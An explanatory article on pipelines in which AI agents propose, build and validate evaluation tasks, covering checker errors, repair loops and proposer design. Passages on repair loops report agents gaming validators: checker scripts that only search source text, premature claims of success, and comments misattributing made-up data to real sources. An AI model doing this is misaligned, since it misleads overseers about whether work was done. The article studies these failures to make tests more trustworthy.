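# Proposer, executor and validator agents for generating AI evaluation tasks

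## What an evaluation item contains and what makes it sound

An AI evaluation is a test in which developers give an AI system some work, apply a marking rule to the result, and report how much of the work passed. Many current evaluations test language-model agents, language models that act over many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other software. A model does this through a scaffold, the program that feeds it inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together. Developers now also use such agents to write the tests. One agent proposes a task, another builds or attempts it, and a third decides whether to keep it.

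### The four parts of an item

An item is one complete test task with four parts. The instruction is the text the agent receives. The environment is the files, software and tools the agent works with. The reference solution is a worked answer that shows the task can be solved. The checker, which many papers call a "verifier", is the program or model that marks an attempt as pass or fail. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes these four parts in Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of agents at the command line. The *Overview* in the documentation for Harbor, a program for running such tests, describes an item as a folder with an instruction file and subfolders for the environment, the solution and the tests.

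In an invented example, the agent's instruction is to total the refunds dated March 2026 in refunds.xlsx and write the sum to total.txt, in pounds to the nearest penny. The environment is a container (an isolated computer system that starts afresh for each attempt). It holds the spreadsheet, which has 400 rows of mixed sales and refunds, and a copy of Python that can open it. The reference solution is a short script that adds up the March refunds and writes 1284.50 to total.txt. The checker opens total.txt and passes the attempt if the amount there equals 1284.50.

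Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends a reference solution for every item because it proves that the task is solvable and that the checker works. However, it proves only that the checker accepts that one solution. The checker may still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

### Four conditions for a sound item

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) defines soundness by two requirements. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the capability under test (task validity), and the checker should report success if and only if the agent succeeded (outcome validity). Item builders may find it easier to work with four conditions: the instruction covers everything the checker tests for, the environment allows success, the checker passes every valid attempt and fails every invalid one, and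 the task exercises the intended skill. An item that breaks any of these is flawed, and its pass or fail verdict does not show whether the agent did, or could have done, the task as its writer intended.

Suppose the refund instruction asked only for the result "in a file", while the checker still opened total.txt. An agent that wrote the right sum to march.txt would fail. Anthropic reports the same fault from an audit of Terminal-Bench, where tests depended on a script being in a location that the instruction had not given. SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks drawn from resolved bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, contains a worse case, which starts from a bug report about a function ignoring one of its settings. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the tests accept a fix only if it raises a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers settled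 on in a discussion the agent cannot see.

An instruction need not spell out everything, because an agent can learn a good deal from the surrounding files. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. OpenAI gave its investigating agents the whole code repository so that they could distinguish ambiguity that nearby code resolves from requirements that nobody could infer. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt.

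The refund task would be impossible if the environment's spreadsheet needed a password that the agent did not have, or if its rows stopped in February. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to inspect a project's history with the program git, in a container that has neither git nor the history.

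A checker can fail an attempt that should pass (false rejection) or pass one that should fail (false acceptance). The refund checker would falsely reject "£1,284.50" if it compared text instead of amounts. It would falsely accept an empty file if it checked only that total.txt existed, and if it only searched the file for the characters 1284.50, it would pass an agent that had pasted in every subtotal it could compute. Such errors can change a score substantially. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, where the checker marked 96.12 as wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. The faulty items account for only part of the rise, because the scaffold also changed.

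The fourth condition is the easiest to overlook, because an item can meet the others and still fail it. If the spreadsheet had a second sheet with the monthly totals already worked out, an agent could follow the instruction and rightly pass by copying the March total, but the developers would not learn whether it can filter and add. A shortcut also exists in the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the section's tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. An unrelated difficulty can have the opposite effect and make an agent fail even though it has the skill being tested. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model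 benchmarks (published sets of items with a common scoring rule) and found that 21.1% required output formats that can be challenging in themselves, so a failure may reflect formatting rather than the skill in question.

Flaws of these kinds are common. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks, of which seven had faults of task validity and seven had faults of outcome validity. Wang and colleagues had an auditing agent read 34,285 items from 168 benchmarks, and it reported a major fault in 25.7% of the items. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. The agent didn't run the items, and some of its findings will be wrong. In a smaller trial, where it also used records of attempts, 58.3% of its findings closely matched faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently set out to fix. Its true accuracy was probably higher, because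 the maintainers' list was incomplete. Wang and colleagues argue that expert authorship doesn't prevent faults, because experts leave out context that they take for granted.

### Proposer, executor and validator

In a pipeline that generates items, the proposer agent decides what each new task will be, which in this example is finding one month's refunds in a mixed ledger. The executor builds the environment, attempts the task, or does both. It might fill in the ledger's 400 rows and then try the task from the instruction alone. The validator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, decides whether to admit the item. A validator that is a language model and examines the item for faults is called a model reviewer. The target model is the one the developers want to measure, and it has that role only once the test is finished. Developers can use the same model in several of these roles.

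Proposer, executor and validator are functions, and one agent can perform more than one of them. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) presents DeskIF-Bench, a test of agents on desktop applications, in which a single "authoring agent" proposes a task and builds its reference solution and checker. A proposal counts only once both exist. The "solving agent" is the target model. The authoring agent may use methods unavailable to the solving agent, such as a programming library in place of the 3D-modelling program Blender. Without an advantage of this kind, the pipeline would tend to produce only tasks that the models under test could already do.

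A checker judges attempts at an item and a validator judges the item itself, but the literature uses "verify" and "validate" for both. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which generates environments for agents that operate computers, separates the two judgments. Several agents attempt each task, and the pipeline judges every attempt with the generated checker, a language model that assesses the record of the attempt, and an agent that inspects the environment's state from before and after the attempt. Because attempts alone do not establish that a task is valid, five further gates assess whether the task is solvable, how hard it is and whether its checker is reliable.

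The refund example shows why a validator cannot judge an item solely by whether an attempt passed. Suppose the checker passes any attempt that leaves a file called total.txt. An executor that writes the wrong sum then passes, which is false acceptance of an attempt. If the validator treats this pass as proof that the item works, it admits the item, which is false acceptance of an item, and every later model that writes any number to the file will also pass. False rejection of an item is the reverse mistake, such as discarding a sound refund task because the executor was too weak to solve it. A published error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts items or attempts.

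### Why developers generate items

Cost is the most obvious reason, as the 2024 screening of SWE-bench illustrates. OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python, who first had to pass tests based on 50 examples labelled by its own engineers. They reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people separately rating each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the problem was and how far the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a rating of 2 or more. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified problems and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the full process discarded 68.3%. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

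That comes to about 5,100 reviews for 500 items, or ten for each item kept, and all of that work was checking, because the bug reports, fixes and tests already existed. OpenAI called the filter probably overzealous, since one cautious reviewer could overrule two others, so the 68.3% is not a measured rate of flawed items. GPT-4o, run in the scaffold that suited it best, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of the screened set. Performance also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI's later audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), showed that some flawed items still got through.

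Tests also become less useful as they saturate. A test is saturated when models pass nearly all the items that can be passed, so further progress barely changes the score. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a team needs a year to write and check a test by hand, the test may be close to saturated soon after release.

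Leakage into training data also spoils a test, because a model may have seen the answers. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Fresh items reduce this risk but don't remove it, because a model that writes a task may be repeating something from its training. Bean and colleagues advise checking generated items for contamination as well.

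Generating evaluation items with agents is not the only option. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken, withdrew its recommendation of the test, and called for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers. It saw agents as increasingly useful for checking items, a more modest role than writing them.

### From single prompts to divided roles

The first model-written tests came from a process much simpler than a pipeline. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published sets of questions about a model's own inclinations, such as whether it would seek power. The section on advanced AI risks had about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, and models wrote about two thirds of the questions. One model call wrote each of these, another determined which answer matched the behaviour being tested, and crowdworkers checked a sample.

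A 2024 critique, *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, examined that portion and found missing questions, missing answer choices and wrong answer keys. It also compared the human-written and model-written questions within each category. In the power-seeking category, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The two sets were not measuring the same thing, but the gap does not show which was the better measure. A language-model judge gave the model-written questions a higher average score for quality.

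Of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review, which covered conference papers up to 2024, 31.2% included items generated by language models. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) warned that such items could be flawed, or could be easier for models from the same family as the one that wrote them. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share training methods or data.

One response was to have the writing model work from source documents instead of its own knowledge. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) argues that it is difficult to produce a useful test from a model's memory but feasible to turn a good document into questions and answers. The writing model has an easier job than the model under test because only the writing model can see the document. Another response was to divide the work between agents,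 and *BenchAgents* (2024) was an early example.

Agent tasks made that division more important, because the parts of an item have to fit together. If the file name in the refund instruction changes, the reference solution and the checker must change too. *MineExplorer* (2026), a test of exploration in Minecraft, cites these linked constraints as its reason for not having a single model write the whole item. One agent selects the tasks, another builds the scene, and another writes the rules for marking progress. A validator then checks that the rules match the tasks and that the steps can be done in an order that respects their dependencies.

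Some parts of the process no longer involve people. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, has 263 paired tasks in 42 environments, and no person curated the environments. Each environment was included after automated checks confirmed that its code loaded, every tool responded, and its example data could be saved and reloaded intact. An environment can pass these checks and still contain a task with an unfair checker.

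### Flaws in training data and flaws in tests

Similar pipelines can produce tests or training environments. In a training environment, a model practises on the items and the checker's verdict serves as its reward. Training can tolerate a fair number of flawed items. If no attempt at an item can pass, a training method that compares attempts at the same item gets no signal from it, and the developer wastes some computing time. False acceptance is more dangerous because it rewards the model for a shortcut, but the developer can still detect the problem by measuring the trained model on a separate test.

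A test has no such safeguard, because its score is the finding. Its flaws also do not average out as items are added, because impossible items lower every model's score and items with a shortcut raise the score of any model that takes it. Suppose that 10 items in a test of 100 are impossible, and that two models score 80 and 85. The second model appears to fail a quarter fewer items than the first, 15 instead of 20, but on the 90 sound items it fails half as many, 5 instead of 10. The distortion gets worse as models improve, because the impossible items make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

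Effects of this size occur in real benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues removed the items their auditing agent had flagged as flawed, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and the rankings of some models changed. A pipeline whose output includes one flawed item in ten may therefore be good enough for training but not for deciding which of two strong models is better.

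## How the three roles work together in a loop

When a validator finds a fault in an item, the pipeline can discard the item or send it back for repair. Repair saves items that are nearly right, but it also gives the agent that built them several chances to get past the validator. Cowork-Gym, a pipeline from Alibaba that makes training environments, repairs its items. The pipeline is unusually well documented because *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes shortened versions of the agents' prompts.

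### The Cowork-Gym loop

The tasks imitate office work in which a person and an agent share a folder and the person may change the request midway. In the refund example, the user might look at the first total, replace refunds.xlsx with a corrected ledger and ask for a new total. Each item therefore includes a simulated user as well as the usual four parts. Zou and colleagues call the whole item an "environment".

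The process starts with a task specification, drawn from either a table of task types or existing documents. Three agents then work on the task. The Builder and the Verifier Constructor share the executor's building work, and the Issue Detector is the validator, although it also attempts the task.

1. The Builder turns the specification into a workspace of real files, a set of permitted tools, and a simulated user with private goals and planned changes. It does the task once to obtain a reference answer, then removes the traces and restores the workspace.
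2. The Verifier Constructor writes the checker in a sandbox isolated from the Builder. It recalculates the key expected values from the input files and gives each requirement a form of evidence and a weight. It then tries the checker on a correct completion and on deliberate failures, such as an untouched workspace or a wrong value.
3. The Issue Detector runs the assembled item. It attempts the task, compares its result with the reference answer, exercises the user's planned changes, and tests the checker on good and bad completions.
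4. The Issue Detector applies the release criteria. The package must have the right structure, and its tools and permissions must be on the approved lists. Nothing the solving agent can see may reveal the answer, the checker or the user's private plans. The score must have at least three meaningful components, and the checker must tell the valid completion from the incomplete, malformed and untouched ones. A critical failure blocks release even if the item's average quality rating is high.
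5. If the item meets every criterion, the pipeline releases it.
6. If it doesn't, the Issue Detector returns each defect, with evidence, to the agent responsible. Faults in the specification, workspace, tools or simulated user go to the Builder, and faults in the checker go to the Verifier Constructor.
7. The revised item goes back to step 3 in a reset sandbox. If it still has defects when the repair budget (the maximum number of rounds) runs out, the pipeline rejects it.

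Zou and colleagues don't give the size of the budget or the number of candidates that exhausted it.

How a defect gets repaired depends partly on which agent receives it. If the refund checker rejects "£1,284.50", the Verifier Constructor can correct the comparison, but the Builder could only add a formatting rule to the instruction, and the item would then partly test formatting. Choosing the right agent requires a correct diagnosis. If the checker and the reference answer disagree, either could be wrong, which is one reason for the Issue Detector to solve the task itself. Its prompt also forbids it from recommending a weaker core check just to get the item accepted.

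### What each agent may see and write

Each agent has its own permissions, and most of the restrictions prevent a particular leak or conflict of interest.

| Agent | May see | May write | What the barrier prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | The task specification and source material | The workspace, tool settings, simulated user and reference answer | Writing a checker that shares its own mistakes |
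| Verifier Constructor | The Builder's package, including the reference answer | The tests folder only | Changing the task or its data to suit the checker |
| Issue Detector | The whole item, including the checker | A report of defects | Approving its own repairs |
| Simulated user | Its private profile, the conversation and permitted files | Messages and authorised file changes | Revealing things the person wouldn't know |
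| Solving agent | The public instruction, shared workspace and permitted tools | The shared workspace | Copying the answer, reading the checker or anticipating the user's changes |

The last barrier needs active checking because the Builder has to do the task and could easily leave its reference answer, a finished total.txt, in the workspace. Every later agent could then pass by leaving the file alone. The Builder's prompt includes an instruction to clean up, and the Issue Detector looks for leftover answers from the solving agent's point of view. Files that the solving agent cannot reach don't count as leaks.

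Some of the barriers are weaker than others. File permissions stop the Verifier Constructor from editing the ledger, but it can read the Builder's answer, and the only safeguard against trusting that answer is a prompt telling it to treat the answer as a hypothesis. If the Builder had wrongly included a February refund, the Verifier Constructor might interpret the instruction in a way that gave the same wrong total. The three agents also run on the same agent software, so they could make the same mistakes despite having separate permissions.

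Hiding too much from a reviewer is also harmful. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured what happens when a model revises its responses using a judge's reports, with ordinary programs scoring the results. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, one round of repair based on a judge that lacked the necessary information broke 66 constraints and fixed 28. Repairs based on a judge that saw the user's request, but not requirements stated elsewhere, did nearly as much damage. Even full information did not guarantee improvement. On a set of school mathematics problems, repairs based on a fully informed judge fixed 23 solutions and broke 29. The study tested single responses rather than whole items, but its results support Cowork-Gym's decision to show the Issue Detector everything and make it run the item as well as read it.

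### What Cowork-Gym's figures measure

The pipeline produced 64,888 environments. Zou and colleagues then collected 77,729 records of agents attempting the tasks and kept 24,732 (31.82%). They kept a record if it was complete and free of leaked information, the checker accepted the outcome, and the agent's claims of success matched what had happened. From these, they selected 17,312 for training based on how useful each was likely to be for a particular model.

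The 31.82% is a share of attempts, not of sound items. There are also too few attempts to judge each item individually, since 77,729 attempts spread over 64,888 items would average about 1.2 per item.

No published figure measures how sound the items are. Zou and colleagues say that larger human audits are needed to establish how often the checkers wrongly accept or reject items. They do show that training on the data improved three models by an average of 8.7, 6.4 and 4.1 points across six benchmarks. But training can still help when some items are flawed, so these gains don't show how sound the collection is.

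### Repairing items or only discarding them

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used both approaches in turning 200 software applications into environments with tasks for training and testing. It used a repair loop to install and configure the software. A creation agent wrote the setup scripts and supplied screenshots and logs as evidence. An audit agent compared the evidence with a checklist and sent back a list of faults. The auditor had to rely on evidence because the creation agent often declared success too early, for instance when the program still showed its setup wizard or contained placeholder data instead of real records.

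For most of the tasks, the same project used a one-way pipeline. An agent wrote and ran five seed tasks for each application, and a cheaper model without tools wrote 75 more imitating them. The pipeline then opened each task, used a vision model to check whether the starting screen matched the description, and discarded the mismatches. This check and the removal of duplicates reduced about 16,000 tasks to 12,103.

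This kind of filter takes little compute, and the model that writes the tasks gets no feedback on why one failed, so it cannot adjust its tasks to pass the filter. But the quality of the output depends heavily on the first draft. In a comparison across ten applications, 88.9% of tasks written from seeds passed the starting-screen check, against 55.2% of tasks written without them. The tasks that pass are also likely to be skewed towards the kinds the model writes correctly on the first try. A task can also start on the correct screen and still be impossible to complete. For a harder set of 200 long tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues checked every task by hand and worked with the agent to repair those that failed.

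Repair can raise the yield considerably. SWE-Universe, another Alibaba project, builds training environments from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared code project. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that letting the building agent revise its work after a failed validation raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%. "Success" here means that the validator accepted the result, a limitation discussed below.

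Test developers have more reason to keep checking after a repair, since a repaired task may be easier or harder than before. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes how this was done for Harbor-Index, a test assembled from existing benchmarks. A language-model judge read attempts at each task and labelled the checker's verdicts as right or wrong. The team repaired or dropped the faulty tasks, ran the models again and repeated the audit until the set stabilised, rather than for a fixed number of rounds. It also removed tasks that repair had made too easy. Of 100 candidates, 82 remained.

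### A loop that keeps the task fixed

In Cowork-Gym, almost every part of an item is open to revision. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoInteract, a loop from Meta that allows much less revision. The training data it makes are conversations in which a simulated user reveals a coding task bit by bit. Each conversation starts from an existing problem with a reference solution and tests.

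A controller, acting as the proposer, pairs the problem with a user profile and plans what the user will disclose and when. A generator carries out the plan by having the simulated user talk to an assistant. An evaluator then decides whether the conversation is realistic, whether it leaks private information such as the solution, and whether the difficulty is right. It judges difficulty by having a weak model and a strong model each answer three times and grading the answers with the original tests. The weak model must score at most 40% and the strong model at least 70%.

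If a conversation fails, the evaluator identifies the reason and the controller revises the plan, for up to five rounds. The problem, its tests and the user profile stay the same, so the controller cannot reach the difficulty target by substituting another problem or changing the marking. In one case, the user's messages identified the code that needed changing, and the weak model scored 67%. The controller removed the clue but also an example file, and the strong model's score fell to 67%, just short of its target. A third version restored the example without revealing the solution. The weak model then scored 25% and the strong model 100%, and the conversation passed.

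Over the five repair rounds, the share of accepted conversations rose from 9.4% to 28.1% for self-contained programming problems and from 26.6% to 50.9% for tasks in whole code repositories. Of the repository conversations that were successfully repaired, 85.5% passed within two rounds, so allowing fewer rounds would have lost little. The acceptance rate for programming problems kept rising through all five rounds. The usual faults also differed: 83.2% of the first drafts of programming problems were too easy, while 35.3% of the repository drafts leaked details of the solution. It would help a team to check this kind of breakdown before setting a repair budget.

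The loop depended on the tests. When Li and colleagues replaced the tests with a language-model judge during data generation, a small model trained on the resulting data averaged 25.0 across three benchmarks. The same model averaged 34.0 with the full method and 21.0 before any training.

*Aligning Autoresearch* also includes AutoBenchmark, a loop that makes tests. One agent writes a benchmark of ten research tasks and revises it over ten iterations to lower the scores of the models that attempt it. Because the easiest way to lower scores is to make the tasks impossible, the agent's own reference solution must earn at least 0.9 out of 1 from the real checker before any model attempts the tasks. The agent has ten submissions per iteration to meet this requirement. Five model reviewers then judge the benchmark on criteria that include correctness and feasibility, and only an iteration that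 passes all five reviews can normally serve as the basis for the next. In one run, the fifth iteration had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed on feasibility. The agent went back to the third iteration and eventually reached 43.5 with a version that passed every review.

Another reviewer compares the public text of the old and new versions and checks whether an independent author who had never seen the models' answers would still have made each change. This is meant to stop the agent from rewording a question just so that the models it has observed get it wrong. As a further check, Li and colleagues run other models on the benchmark and never show the agent the results. They don't hold back any reviewers, however. The agent reads all five verdicts after each iteration and has the exact wording of the criteria. Muse Spark 1.1 both writes the benchmark and acts as all five reviewers.

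### Repairs that satisfy only the validator

In a repair loop, the builder can succeed with any change that removes the validator's objection, including an easier change that the validator cannot distinguish from a real repair. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because repeated review gives a flawed item more chances to pass. Suppose a validator has a 10% chance of mistakenly passing a certain flawed item each time it reviews it. A one-way pipeline reviews the item only once, but if the builder in a loop resubmits it five times without fixing it, and the validator's mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes rises to 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A validator that always gives the same verdict on the same item avoids this problem, but the builder can still vary the item until some version passes.

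SWE-Universe has the clearest evidence that builders take such shortcuts. Its building agent writes a script to check solutions, and basic validation requires the script to fail on the faulty code and pass on the corrected code. Some agents met this condition with scripts that never ran the program and only searched the source files for text that the correction had added. A later attempt could therefore pass by including that text in code that didn't work.

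Chen and colleagues measured how common this was on 320 pull requests. Under the basic validation, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 85.62%, the highest rate of the nine models they compared. Once they excluded the text-matching scripts, its rate fell to 75.62% and it came third, so more than one in nine of its apparent successes were checkers that didn't test the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 85.00% to 77.81%, and Alibaba's own model, which had been trained on examples without the shortcut, fell from 82.50% to 78.44%. These figures show that builders use the shortcut, but they don't show whether repeated repair makes it more common, because they don't separate first attempts from later ones.

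The SWE-Universe pipeline now has a language model inspect each script inside the loop, and it treats a text-matching script as a failed attempt. This pushes the builder to write scripts that run the code. But the builder also learns what the inspector objects to, and the same Alibaba model does both jobs, so a better-disguised script might still pass. In *Gym-Anything*, comments in one setup script attributed patient data to real public-health sources, when the script used made-up fixed values. The model that had built the environment audited the data and accepted it as realistic, but a different model found the problem.

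Repeated repair can also reduce one kind of checker error while leaving another unchanged. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) considers checkers that rely on a list of acceptable answers. Reviewers readily notice a wrong answer on the list but seldom notice that a right one is missing. If they only remove entries, the checker accepts fewer wrong attempts but keeps rejecting the same correct ones. For example, a refund checker might begin by accepting "1284.50" and, wrongly, "1284". Review would remove "1284", but if "£1,284.50" was missing at the start, it would still be missing after ten rounds. A pipeline can avoid this problem by having agents produce varied correct attempts and confirming that the checker accepts them.

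A builder that does whatever the reviewer says may damage a sound item. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a math problem that a model had correctly answered with 17. A reviewer objected, citing a geometry theorem that didn't support its point, and the model changed its answer to 7. If this happened to a reference answer, the pipeline could produce a checker that fails every correct attempt.

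The best way to check a repair is to run it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tried to repair SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests accepted wrong fixes. One model wrote extra tests, and a language-model judge predicted whether they would block the wrong fixes. The judge rated seven of the vulnerable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the new tests, only one was. Of all the model-written tests, 61.9% rejected the reference solution, so adding them would have made tasks reject correct fixes. Discarding those tests first helped, but the judge was still wrong in 16 of the 42 remaining cases where it predicted that a test would work and running the test could confirm or refute the prediction.

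Rajan had much better results when a repair counted only if the reference solution passed the new test and the wrong fix failed it. By that standard, the method produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes found in one coding agent's training data. Each test is known to block one particular wrong fix, but a different wrong fix might still pass.

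## The proposer: where task ideas come from

Repairing an item can make it solvable and its checker fair, but seldom changes what the item is about. If a proposer writes forty versions of the same refund task and never asks an agent to reconcile two ledgers, a validator that judges items one at a time will find nothing wrong. The proposer therefore has to supply ideas that can become sound items and that together form a representative sample of the skill.

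### What a plain request produces

The simplest proposer is a model with a prompt that describes the test and asks for items. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used ten criteria to measure how well this works for question-and-answer tests. The two validity criteria are whether the reference answers are right and whether the questions test the requested ability. The three diversity criteria cover wording, meaning and behaviour. Behavioural diversity is high when different models fail different questions. The two difficulty criteria are whether the difficulty labels match models' actual error rates and how hard the hardest questions are. The other three criteria apply to the whole test and cover whether it scores models the way a human-written test does, whether rewording the request changes the results, and what it costs.

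GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the mathematics questions. They scored 0.692 for correct answers, on a scale where the human-written MATH test scores 1. A language-model judge gave these scores, and Yuan and colleagues corrected them for the length of the judge's reasoning, because longer reasoning went with lower scores. The questions varied less in wording and meaning than the human ones, and the hardest were easier than the hardest human questions. Asking for a particular difficulty had little effect. The correlation between requested and actual difficulty was 0.115, though it was only 0.178 for MATH's own difficulty labels. The questions did stay on topic, and they cost about $0.002 each.

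Yuan and colleagues then built BenchMaker, a pipeline that adds a series of remedies to the plain request. The table shows how the mathematics test changed as they added each remedy to the previous ones.

| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign random attributes to each question and keep the most distinctive of five drafts | Variety of wording | 7.105 | 8.627 |
| Have the model check each step as it writes | Correct answers | 0.660 | 0.928 |
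| Have the model answer the question several times and compare any conflicting solution with the original | Correct answers | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Use the model's own failure rate as the difficulty label | Match with actual difficulty | 0.202 | 0.424 |
| Show the model its hardest questions so far and ask for a harder one | Error rate on the hardest questions | 0.434 | 0.601 |
| Add written strategies for making questions harder | Error rate on the hardest questions | 0.601 | 0.650 |

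The two remedies that made questions harder undid part of what other remedies had gained, lowering the correctness score from 0.987 to 0.922. Correcting the answers had earlier cut the error rate on the hardest questions from 0.548 to 0.434, so some of their apparent difficulty probably came from wrong answer keys. The diversity remedies changed the text but not what the test measured, since behaviour diversity was 0.366 before them and 0.365 after.

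With the finished pipeline, the correlation between 21 models' scores on the generated mathematics test and their scores on the human-written one rose from 0.654 to 0.931. Yuan and colleagues also read 80 of BenchMaker's questions themselves and found three wrong answers and three confusing questions, an error rate of 7.5%.

### Giving the proposer something to work from

Most pipelines give the proposer more than a description of the test, such as a taxonomy of the kinds of task the test should contain. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines 16 job roles, or personas, with four levels of difficulty to test agents on Windows desktops. The levels are tasks in a single program, sequences across several programs, tasks with decisions along the way, and impossible tasks that the agent should decline. For each persona, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 receives a description of the daily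 routine and the programs involved, and searches the web for real pages that a task can use.

A second stage, the refiner, removes near-duplicates and checks that web addresses work and that the files in the instruction match the planned environment. It also rewrites vague marking criteria and turns preliminary steps, such as opening a spreadsheet, into starting conditions, such as a spreadsheet at a given location. Four people then reject tasks that are ambiguous, depend on subjective judgement or need software that isn't available. Another agent creates the files only after this review, so the pipeline doesn't build environments for rejected tasks. This process produced 181 tasks.

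A grid of personas and levels shows which combinations have no tasks, but it doesn't control what the tasks in the other cells contain. Excel appears in 73 of the 181 tasks and the email program Thunderbird in 72, while the media player VLC and the Snipping Tool appear in one each. Real office work may be this uneven, but the grid isn't evidence that it is. Personas also help less when the job doesn't affect the task. Yuan and colleagues found that personas added little variety in meaning to mathematics questions, presumably because an accountant and a nurse solve an equation the same way.

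For *Gym-Anything*, which makes both training and test tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues based the taxonomy on economic data. They combined US figures on employment, wages and computer use with a language model's estimates of which software each occupation uses, to estimate how much economic activity depends on each program. This is a better reason for including a program than the proposer's familiarity with it. However, only about 3,400 of the 16,600 programs they listed could run free of charge, without an online account or special hardware. They replaced important programs that couldn't with the closest ones that could.

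Existing documents are another source of ideas. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns a collection of documents into a test. It splits each document into passages and summarizes the whole document. Several models then read a passage alongside the summary and write questions, answers, and exact quotations that support the answers. A program discards a question if its quotations don't closely match the passage. This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation may still fail to support the answer.

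Human annotators judged about 85% of a sample of 2,000 questions valid, though the rate varied with the model that wrote them. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest rate, 96%, but wrote a narrow range of routine questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B had the widest range and slightly lower validity, while DeepSeek V3 did well on both. A team that chose its proposer only by how many items passed validation could easily end up with the one that had the narrowest range.

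A proposer can also study where earlier agents failed. Aggarwal and colleagues made their harder set of 200 tasks, one for each program, this way. They ran a strong agent on the existing tasks, and a second agent then read the records, worked out why some tasks had low pass rates, and wrote a new task around the common kinds of failure. The second agent also had eight guidelines on topics such as realistic data and objective marking. The best model passed 27.5% of the finished tasks. A set made this way measures the weaknesses of the agent under study better than it measures how often those weaknesses matter in ordinary work.

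*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) had already automated the search for weak spots, though with models that are now old. GPT-4 proposed topics and wrote about 50 questions on each, which another model answered. GPT-4 then used that model's accuracy to propose harder topics, for eight rounds of five topics each. To avoid trivia, AutoBencher counted a knowledge topic only if its Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 views. GPT-4 could consult the articles when writing questions, but the models under test could not.

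The final choice of topic depended on a weighted sum of difficulty, separability and novelty. Difficulty was the best model's error rate, and separability was the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. Novelty was 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual scores and the scores that existing tests would predict. Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production, was one topic that scored well. Google's Gemini Pro ranked 6th on average on human-written economics tests but 16th on Fordism, while OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8th to 2nd. Because the search picks topics for their surprising rankings, some of the surprise may be due to chance. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues reported a 5% error rate for the questions and left diversity and coverage to future work.

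### Starting from the request or from the solution

A proposer can write the request first and leave the solution and checker for later. It can also start with a solution, or with an end state that a program can check, and then write a request that leads to it. For the refund item, a solution-first pipeline would filter a ledger by date, add up the amounts, store the total, and then write a request from an invented person who needs that total.

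This order makes it easier to ensure that a task is solvable, because a working solution exists before the request does. But the request may still leave out something the agent needs. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) dealt with both points when they used their pipeline, TASTE, to extend τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench.

1. A simple statistical model generates sequences of tool names, such as looking up a booking, searching for flights and changing the booking. At each step it favours tools that often come next in sequences a language model has judged plausible, and avoids those that come next in implausible ones.
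2. From 2,000 candidates, the pipeline groups similar sequences and takes the most central one from each group.
3. A language model invents a customer whose problem calls for that sequence, and creates the database records.
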